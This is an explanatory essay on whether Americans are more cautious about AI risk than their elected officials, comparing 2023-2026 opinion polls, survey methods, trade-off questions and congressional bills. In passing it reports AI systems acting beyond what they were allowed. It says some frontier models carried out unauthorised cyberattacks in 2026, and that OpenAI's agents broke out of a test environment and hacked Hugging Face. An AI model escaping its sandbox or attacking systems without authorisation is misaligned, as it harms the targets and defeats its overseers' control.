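# Is the public more cautious about AI risk than its elected officials?

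## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said that artificial intelligence (AI) was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). At the end of that month, President Donald Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). He later told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

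These facts give reason to suspect that the American public is more cautious about AI than its elected officials. Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models now solve long problems and write code on their own, and in 2026 some of them carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorized. The precautionary position is that governments should slow, test or restrict AI before anyone has proved harm, even if that means some loss of speed or growth.

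Elected officials here range from town council members to the president, and they disagree about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes even a moratorium, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told AI companies to "go ahead" if they thought they should slow down, but this comparison excludes his view because he was not elected.

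### The argument from democratic myopia

The suspicion matters because it runs against a familiar complaint about democracy. Democratic myopia is the alleged tendency of elected governments to neglect long-term risks because voters reward near-term results. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Voters discount the future: the later a harm or a benefit comes, the less weight they give it.
2. Elected officials who seek re-election follow voters.
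3. So public policy neglects long-term risks.

Suppose a voter discounts the future at 5% a year. A harm she would rate at 100 if it struck today rates only about 9 if it would strike in fifty years (100 divided by 1.05 fifty times over). Preventing it would not seem worthwhile to her if the measure imposed a burden she rates at 20 now, and a House member who needs her vote again within two years has little reason to support it.

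If the argument held for AI, one would expect voters to want the benefits now and officials to oblige them. Voters who ask for caution would be evidence against premise 1, and officials who refuse it would be evidence against premise 2. Policy might still neglect long-term risk in that case, as the argument concludes, but the cause would have to be something other than short-sighted voters, such as party loyalty, money or rivalry with China.

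Both inferences need more support than they appear to. A voter may want AI slowed because she fears for her job next year, even if she gives little weight to the distant future. An official may ignore a poll on AI because he has learned that hardly anyone votes on the subject. This is consistent with a narrower version of premise 2, that officials follow voters on the issues that decide their votes.

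It is also uncertain whether the danger is long-term. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as writing that AI's builders believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm four years away counts for about 82% as much as the same harm today. So even a very impatient person who believes Coxon could want AI slowed.

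### Three comparisons

The idea that the public and the people in charge disagree about AI dates back to at least 2023. That year, a poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of voters favored slowing AI down and 8% favored speeding it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that the results "appear to show a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". But the poll surveyed ordinary Americans and had no elite sample, so it couldn't show whether the two groups disagreed. Elites also disagree with one another. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking for slower development, while Trump was dismissing the idea.

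A researcher has to choose what evidence about elected officials to compare with the poll. Writers often conflate the three options.

- Officials' private views, meaning what they think when no voter, donor or party leader is listening. A researcher can only get at these through confidential surveys and interviews, which busy officials tend to decline or to pass to their staff.
- Officials' public positions, meaning their speeches, the bills they sponsor and their recorded votes. These are easy to collect. They are also what officials want people to see.
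- Enacted policy, meaning the laws, regulations and budgets in force. An opinion-policy gap is a difference between what a majority says it wants and what government does, so it belongs to this comparison alone.

The answer can depend on whether researchers measure officials' private views or their public positions. Suppose 70% of voters in a state want an independent laboratory to test every new frontier model for three months before its release. In an anonymous university survey, 71 of the state's 100 legislators agree, so in private they are about as cautious as the public. But because party leaders fear that AI firms will move away, only 25 legislators support the test in speeches and votes. A researcher who looks at public positions will report that officials are far less cautious than voters.

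A court has ruled that an old product-safety statute covers AI, so no firm may release a new model in the state until a government laboratory has tested it for two years. Only 30% of voters want a wait that long, so the state is more cautious than its people when measured by enacted policy. All three findings are correct, and a journalist could accurately report any of them in a headline.

Each of these gaps would also call for a different explanation. If officials privately worry less than voters do, perhaps elections favor confident people, or officials hear mostly from industry. If officials share the worry but keep quiet, the reason may be party discipline, donors, or a misreading of their own voters. If they speak up but still pass nothing, legislative procedure may be the cause.

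In late 2026, the positions that members of the US Congress took publicly on AI risk differed from the policy Congress enacted. According to Giella, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran worked on a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to shut them down. Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill on national standards for tracking AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. But in September the Senate blocked a shutdown bill from Republican John Kennedy. Congress would therefore appear more cautious if judged by its bills and speeches than by the laws it passed.

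Some government action falls between a position and a law. According to Reuters, the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal and external reviews of their systems, but it is voluntary and states no consequences for companies that fail to comply. A researcher could classify it as policy or as a public statement. Treating it as equivalent to a binding rule would make the gap between the public and its officials look smaller than it is.

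The level of government makes a difference too. In a July 2025 speech, Trump called for federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. He wanted "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states" (KIOS, *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race*, 2025). Preemption would not necessarily favor industry. A strict federal law would add rules in states that have none, while a loose one would undo stricter existing state rules. In early December 2026, members of Congress still had not agreed on whether federal restrictions should preempt state standards, the Associated Press reported. Until they do, a voter's state government may share her caution even if the federal government doesn't.

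Pollsters sometimes ask about the gap directly. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said that the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. These answers are good evidence of how voters see officials but weaker evidence of where officials stand, since most people do not follow bills through committee.

### Cautious, long-sighted or right

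A person can be cautious about AI without looking far ahead. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was people losing jobs, including his own. That worry is reasonable and possibly near-term. If most cautious voters are like him, we can learn little from a cautious majority about how democracies treat the distant future.

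People can also be long-sighted without being precautionary. Johnson opposes a moratorium because, he says, the United States would lose a race with China, which he calls a threat to every American. He may be mistaken, but he is accepting risks today to avoid a future danger. An enthusiast who wants AI sooner because her grandchildren might need the cures it brings is long-sighted in the same sense, but not at all precautionary.

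Polls cannot settle whether slowing AI down would be right. That depends on how likely the harms are, whether a slowdown in one country would prevent them, and what people would lose by waiting, and a large majority can be wrong about any of these. A gap between public and official opinion also does not by itself show that officials have failed. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. On his view, an official who resists a mistaken majority is doing the job. People who think of representatives as delegates, sent to carry out what voters want, will see the same conduct as a breach of trust.

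### How to read the polls

Public opinion, unlike the private views of officials, is easy to measure, but it is harder to measure well. The first thing to check is how the respondents were recruited.

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster cannot see. For example, people who enjoy answering questions online may be more at ease with technology. How people answer a poll does not reliably show how they were selected. In one Fox News poll based on a national voter file, 635 people spoke to interviewers by cellphone and 116 by landline. Another 250 answered online after receiving a text message, but they had not signed up as volunteers.

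Random selection alone does not make a poll representative, because many of the people selected never answer. Pollsters therefore weight the replies, counting some people for more and others for less until the sample resembles the population. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists weights for that month's poll based on a government population survey and on turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, so if people who fear AI are more willing to talk about it than others of the same age, schooling and vote, the poll will still overstate how many people fear AI.

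The margin of error measures how far a poll result may differ from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95 samples in 100 will land within that distance of the true share. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 points. Halving it takes four times as many people, and it is much wider for small groups. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* from early 2026, the sample of 1,330 included 115 independents. The formula gives a margin of under 3 points for the whole sample and about 9 for the independents, before any allowance for weighting.

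The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, but pollsters often report a margin for samples of volunteers too. Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that Noble Predictive Insights, a polling firm, surveyed 2,527 registered voters in April 2025 through an opt-in online panel and text messages and gave a margin of 2 points. That is almost exactly what the formula gives for a random sample of that size, and it leaves out any error caused by who volunteers.

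Wording can shift a survey result by more than the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 16% of adults answered "not sure" in a February 2026 survey. Without that option, they would have had to pick a side or skip the question. Many questions also let people choose caution without giving anything up. David Byler, head of research at Noble Predictive, remarked that for a person with an ordinary job, "you don't lose anything by regulating AI". Such a person may say yes to regulation without having weighed it against anything.

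A trade-off question makes respondents choose between caution and something else they value, such as growth or a lead over China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports one from Fox News. In that poll, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is a real trade-off but a mild one, since few people like to oppose being careful.

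Even a sincere preference may have little effect on how a person votes. Salience is how much an issue counts in a person's attention or vote, as distinct from which side the person takes. *عمالقة التكنولوجيا بعد الانتخابات... نهاية «شهر العسل» أم إعادة تفاوض على النفوذ؟*, an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, cites the Associated Press in reporting that about three-quarters of voters in the November 2026 midterms opposed having a data center, one of the large computing sites that AI runs on, in their own community. Only about a quarter called the issue decisive in their vote for Congress. An official who looks only at the level of opposition will overestimate the electoral risk of supporting a data center.

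Organized money also has more room to influence politicians when voters give an issue little weight. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A candidate who expects AI to decide few votes may still expect a well-funded super PAC to run advertisements about it.

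## What does the public say about the pace and regulation of AI?

In the AP-NORC poll conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said its pace was "about right", and 8% said it was "too slow" (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In July, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source community for AI, and in September OpenAI canceled the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

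People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily expect the government to slow it down, and some may think nobody can. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said there was nothing he could do to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". But AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritize. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 8 in 10 named protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half thought it highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Respondents could call several of these goals important, so we can't tell from their answers which goal they would give up for another.

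Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults online for Reuters, including 3,526 registered voters, over six days ending October 5. The margin of error was 2 points. Majorities of voters said that the Trump administration and Congress did not take AI risks seriously enough, and a third of Republicans said this about the administration. Reuters also reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. Congress had passed no general guardrails by then, so "stricter" could mean almost anything, from a disclosure rule to a ban.

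### Why the share ranges from half to 71%

The share of people who said AI was moving too fast varied across other 2026 polls. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of voters said so in a September poll. That poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a top target of the AI industry in his failed run for Congress in New York. YouGov (2026) found the highest share, 71%, in a May poll for The Economist. Fox News (2026) and the Pew Research Center found shares between these two. Pew's figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a panel of 5,119 adults, conducted mostly online and partly by telephone.

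| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Share saying "too fast" or "too quickly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, on the poll for Bores's group | September | 1,502 registered voters | AI's speed | about 50% |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI in the United States | about 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | AI's advance | 63% |
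| Los Angeles Times, on the AP-NORC poll | September 24–28 | US adults | AI's development | 64% |
| YouGov, for The Economist | May 9–11 | US adults | AI's advance | 71% |

The two lowest shares come from polls of registered voters, and the other three from polls of all adults. This difference can explain only part of the spread. In the October Reuters/Ipsos sample, 78% of the adults were registered voters. If half of registered voters say AI is moving too fast, as in the poll for Bores's group, and every unregistered adult says the same, the share among all adults would be 0.78 × 50 + 0.22 × 100, or 61%. Even with this extreme assumption, the share is below AP-NORC's 64% and well below YouGov's 71%.

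Sampling error is also too small to explain the low figure, since the margin of error for a random sample of 1,502 people is about 2.5 points at an even split. The sponsor's interest doesn't explain it either, because a group that campaigns on AI safety would presumably have welcomed a higher figure.

Wording probably matters more. Pew asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly" (63%), "too slowly" (2%) or "at about the right pace" (19%), and also offered "not sure" (16%). AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of them. Its "too fast" share is almost the same as Pew's, but its other two answers total 35%, compared with 21% in Pew's poll. Perhaps people who would tell Pew they are unsure tend to choose "about right" when they have to pick, although the surveys were also seven months apart. Among Pew respondents who took a position, 75% said AI was advancing too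 quickly (63 divided by 84).

YouGov's own polls also differ. In a survey that ended on June 1, three weeks after the one with the 71% result, it asked Americans a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said "too quickly". Two of the three groups were below 71% and none was above it, so the overall share must have been lower than in the earlier poll, though opinion may not have changed.

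Answers may also depend on whether a question asks about the use of AI or its development. Fox News asked about use, which could bring to mind a chatbot at the doctor's office, while a question about development may make people think of AI laboratories. Someone could easily think AI is being adopted too hastily and have no view on the pace of its development.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of adults said that AI was moving faster than they had expected. This figure does not belong in the table because it measures surprise at the pace, and a person can be surprised by the pace but pleased with it.

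All of these polls depend on people who are willing to answer. Pew recruits its panel at random, and 87% of the panelists it contacted for the February survey completed it. But only 12% of the people it had tried to recruit answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. Weighting may not remove the error if this 3% have unusual attitudes to AI. Still, pollsters who recruit people in different ways keep finding that more people say AI is moving too fast than too slowly, by at least 50 points in every poll in the table that gives both shares. Nonresponse alone is unlikely to produce so large a margin.

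The news seems not to have mattered much. In January, Fox News found that about 60% of people disliked the pace of AI, and in February Pew found 63%, months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. AP-NORC found 64% afterwards. The pollsters asked different questions, so a modest shift is possible, but there is no sign in these numbers that the incidents frightened the public into caution. Most people who disliked the pace in the autumn probably already disliked it in the winter.

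### Support for regulation

More people call for regulation of AI than object to its pace. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% thought it was doing enough.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure. In its survey of 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel, conducted between June 16 and July 19, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Quinnipiac reports no "too much" answer, so its respondents had fewer ways to express satisfaction, which may account for some of the difference. The 8% matters more than that difference because it means few people agree with American politicians who want less regulation of AI.

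Many respondents who were not pessimistic about AI also held this view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) breaks down an earlier wave of the survey, from February and March, by what people expected of AI. Among those who thought its impact on the country would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little. Among those who expected good and bad in equal measure, 57% agreed. In the small group that expected a very positive impact, 43% wanted more regulation and 53% were content with the current amount.

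Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that the public and AI experts both worried more about too little government regulation of AI than about too much. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that in 2024, 58% of the public worried more that regulation would not go far enough, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

Experts and the public disagree sharply about AI's benefits. The Next Web (2026) cites Pew's finding that 73% of the experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. The experts lean toward regulation despite being more optimistic, so it is hard to dismiss the public's wish for rules as mere ignorance. But an expert who fears weak regulation may still want AI to develop quickly, so the comparison supports the public's views on regulation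 more than its views on pace.

### The trend since 2023

Polls from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because people were judging much weaker systems. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that May in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects. The AI Policy Institute found the same year that 72% of voters wanted AI slowed down. AP-NORC's lower figure of 64% doesn't show that caution has declined, because it came from a different pollster and a question about what was happening rather than what should happen.

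Trends are easier to identify when a single pollster repeats a question, as Gallup has done with Bentley University every year since 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believed that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also declined in the last year, from 31% to 27%, but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

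Quinnipiac's polls show the same recent shift. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. That is far above Gallup's 39%, mostly because Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. Quinnipiac did not offer that option. The two levels are not comparable, but both pollsters found a clear rise within about a year, which makes the rise more credible.

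Americans were also using AI more during that year. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. For two years, Gallup's results were consistent with people relaxing as the technology became familiar, but in 2026 goodwill toward AI stopped growing even though familiarity continued to increase.

Opinion on regulation has changed less, perhaps because so many people already wanted it. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of a probability sample of 4,446 adults, in which 68% thought the government should regulate AI for public safety and 61% for economic stability. Quinnipiac's "not doing enough" share rose from 69% to 74% between its two polls.

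In Annenberg's surveys, the share answering "too little" went from 65% to 68% over four months in 2026. The confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so opinion may not have changed. Most respondents took both surveys, and comparing each person's two answers also showed no clear shift. Opinion on data centers moved more than opinion on regulation. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond the margin of error.

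### Party, age and use of AI

Majorities in both parties gave the cautious answer, but the gap between the parties varies a lot from poll to poll. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll that ended on June 1, the gap was 5 points. Republicans may have become less worried over the summer as President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, or the difference may come from the wording. Two polls by different firms are not enough to tell which. The 54% figure is also close enough to half that, given sampling error, the true share of Republicans may not be a majority.

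Republican support for regulation is more secure. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little, up from 53% and 77% in the winter. Republicans gave this answer while their party held the White House and Congress.

The share for independents is less certain. Annenberg's first release gave 72% for the winter survey, but its August tables give 61% for the same interviews. The difference may arise because the later tables include people who did not answer the party question among independents. Before quoting a poll on independents and AI, it helps to check how many independents it included and how it defined them.

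Annenberg also asked in the winter whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas had she won the 2024 election. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. Annenberg presents this as evidence that AI is less polarized than other issues. The partisan gap on AI was smaller than on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was still large. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say Harris would have done better, compared with 75 or 76 points on those three issues. Voters seem to have partisan views on who should handle AI even though they largely agree that someone should regulate it.

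Polls differ on how views of AI's pace vary by age. In January, Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. In February, Pew found no real difference, with 61% to 65% of every age group saying so. In late September, AP-NORC found the opposite pattern to Fox News, with 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or older giving that answer.

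Young people may really have changed their minds over this period. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and the latter increase was the largest in any age group. But Fox News surveyed only registered voters, who may differ from others their age, and results for small age groups are noisy. The safest conclusion is that young Americans, who use AI the most, are not noticeably more relaxed about it than older Americans.

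In Pew's survey, women were more likely than men to say that AI was advancing too quickly (68% to 58%), and men were about 10 points more likely to find the pace right. Majorities of white, Hispanic, Asian and Black adults also said "too quickly". Asian adults were about twice as likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives as a negative one (41% to 20%), yet roughly six in ten or more of them said it was advancing too quickly.

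In Annenberg's summer survey, most respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, however often they had used it in the past month. The share was 63% among heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day, 70% among light users, and 71% among people who had not used it at all. The margin of error on the 8-point difference between heavy users and non-users is about 9 points, so the two groups may not differ at all on this question. Heavy users were more likely than non-users to be satisfied with the current amount of regulation (29%, against 15%) and less likely to say that there was too much (6%, against 13%).

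In Quinnipiac's poll, half of the adults who said they knew a great deal about AI were "very concerned" about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People may overrate their knowledge, and worry may lead them to read more. But if the public's caution came mainly from unfamiliarity, the people who say they know least should be the most concerned.

### Rules from a government that people doubt

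Most Americans doubt that their government would regulate AI well. In a Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in it to do so "effectively", up from 62% in August 2024. That total includes 41% who answered "not too much" and 26% who answered "none". Another 20% had some confidence, and only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit. Similarly, a Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a view that Fox News says has hardly changed since 2023.

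Roughly a third of Americans, at least, want more AI regulation but doubt that the government can do it well. In Annenberg's winter wave, 65% said that the government had done too little, and in Pew's survey, conducted during the same weeks, 67% doubted its ability to regulate AI. If both figures hold for all adults, at least 32% (65 + 67 − 100) must hold both opinions. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 44% (0.65 × 0.67).

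This is less contradictory than it sounds, partly because some of the doubt is about who is in office. In 2024, with Joe Biden as president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. In 2026, with Donald Trump as president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. If confidence depends on which party holds the White House, it may shift again when the other party wins it. But partisanship doesn't explain all of the doubt, since most Republicans still lacked confidence when their own party was in charge. Leaving matters to the companies is hardly more popular. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

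People also disagree about who should write the rules. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In total, 61% chose some part of government, but no single part came close to a majority. Annenberg's winter survey offered only two choices, and 52% preferred the federal government to take the lead, while 15% preferred the states and a third were not sure. In the dispute over preemption, members of Congress who want to override state laws can cite the Annenberg result, and governors who want to keep those laws can cite the Fox News poll.

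Trust in the parties to handle AI is also low. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped to handle it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but did not think Democrats would do a better job. She still wanted protections for children, teenagers and privacy.

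## Does the caution survive when people are shown the costs?

People give nothing up when they tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI, and some may never have thought about AI policy before. The organization that paid for the poll may also have wanted that answer. Holding the precautionary position means accepting some loss of speed or growth, so a poll that doesn't mention any loss cannot show that people hold it.

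### Habitual agreement and non-attitudes

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. It is most likely to matter when a pollster reads out a claim and asks whether people agree. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes three such questions from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In one, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". In another, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure that somebody deals with it. This second statement combines two claims, and a voter who agreed only about the risk had no way to say so. For each of the three statements, no more than 8% disagreed.

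In eight other questions, the institute described a proposal, gave arguments for and against it, and asked whether people supported it. Support ranged from 55% to 71% and opposition from 13% to 26%. The drop in support is a good reason to suspect that the figures above 80% are too high, though it does not measure acquiescence precisely because the proposals were different from the three statements.

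A habit of agreeing should raise support for regulating any industry, and there is some sign of this. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked 1,116 adult citizens in March whether various industries should be regulated more or less. More than half wanted at least somewhat more regulation of tobacco, utilities, and oil and gas. But 59% wanted AI "much more regulated", compared with 44% for cryptocurrency, the next highest, and 33% for oil and gas. A general liking for regulation can't explain why support is so much higher for AI.

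The political scientist Philip Converse raised a deeper problem in 1964. He examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some subjects, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews, seemingly at random. Converse concluded that they had no opinion and had made up an answer because an interviewer wanted one. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

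Some people probably don't have settled opinions about AI policy. In March 2026, 34% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" about AI and 19% that they knew "hardly anything". Early polls also gave unstable results. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines; 55% were in favor and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked a very similar question and estimated that 70% were in favor and 21% against.

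The two organizations' results were even further apart on whether AI would do more good than harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% thought it would, compared with 48% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and it offered fewer answer options. Rethink Priorities warned that questions about such a new subject could produce "pseudo-opinions". People have had three more years to form real opinions, but the Quinnipiac figures suggest that many still feel unsure about the subject.

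### Caution against speed

Trade-off questions are a better test because respondents can't simply agree and have to turn something down. Fox News asked one in December 2025 (Fox News, 2025) and another in May 2026 (Fox News, 2026). *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a question that Gallup asked in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in AI. Politico's May 2026 *Poll* compares Trump voters who identify with the "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement with those who do not.

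| Poll | Cautious option | Rival option | Cautious option vs. rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% to 19% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Vigers and Lall, on Gallup's 2025 survey | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
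| Politico, non-MAGA Trump voters | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% cautious |
| Politico, MAGA Trump voters | The same | The same | 42% to 42% |

People answering without an opinion cannot easily produce results as lopsided as the first three. If they pick an option at random, half of them will choose speed. Only 19% of respondents chose speed in the December Fox poll. Even if all of them were guessing, roughly another 19% would have guessed the other way, which leaves 61% who really preferred careful development. The calculation fails if people with no opinion are drawn to the word "careful".

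A more serious weakness is that neither Fox question mentioned a downside to caution. A voter could choose careful development while believing the United States would stay ahead of China anyway, and most people would put "the public" before "innovation" on almost any subject. Gallup's question is stronger because Gallup told people that AI might develop more slowly, and 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats still chose the rules. But the question was about maintaining rules, so the cautious answer also sounded like no change, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

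Politico's question is the only one in the table in which American caution helps China, and it produced the least caution. The shares of Trump voters who chose safety were 25 and 37 points below the Republican share in Gallup's survey. The comparison is rough, because the polls were about a year apart and not every Trump voter is a Republican, but fear of China probably explains much of the difference. This matters for elected officials because Republicans who face a primary depend heavily on MAGA voters, who were evenly split on Politico's question.

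An older survey by America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, questioned the same people before and after they considered the China argument. It asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development. At first, 66% wanted limits and 19% wanted speed. The pollsters then asked about the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for limits fell to 50%, still ahead of support for speed, which rose to 33%. The pollsters did not remind respondents of the dangers of AI in between, so a debate with arguments on both sides might have moved them less.

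The majorities may favor caution partly because people want an American lead, but not very strongly. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, at least 59% must have wanted both. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports the same combination in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

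Pollsters who ask how important each goal is find a clear order. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI development, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, people rated human control of AI and the protection of workers well above innovation and competition with China. Most also rated growing the economy and limiting environmental harm highly. Democrats cared more than Republicans about the environment, and Republicans cared more about growth and China, but the Los Angeles Times reports that most people in both parties rated human control and workers' protection highly. If people had to choose between these goals, most would probably sacrifice the ones they rated lower.

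It seems unlikely that people favor caution mainly because they take an American lead in AI for granted. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the firm Morning Consult conducted for an association of technology companies, found in November 2025 that 48% said the United States was leading and 25% said China was. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found nearly the reverse, with Americans three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in developing AI as to say that the United States was, though many were not sure. Whether opinion changed or the wording differed too much to compare, people do not seem to have firm beliefs about who is ahead. Between those two polls, Fox News found 80% on the cautious side in both December 2025 and May 2026.

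Young voters are less cautious than older voters when they have to choose. In the May Fox poll, 66% of those under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the June survey, shows that half of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted compulsory rather than voluntary government safety reviews, compared with 65% of all voters. In some polls, young adults complain about the pace of AI at least as much as older adults do, so they may dislike how AI is developing but not trust the government to restrain it.

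These trade-offs are all abstract. The pollsters did not say how much AI development would slow, what China would do with a lead, or what respondents might personally lose, such as a medical treatment that arrives two years late. People tend to react more strongly to a specific loss than to the word "slower", so the polls may overstate how much people would give up for caution. The pollsters also did not describe a specific accident that faster development might cause, which could bias the answers in the other direction.

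### How sponsors word their questions

Polling on preemption shows how much a sponsor can influence a result. In November 2025, TechNet asked registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". They chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. The question had no "unsure" option, although 21% chose "unsure" when the same poll asked whether Congress or the president should make the decision.

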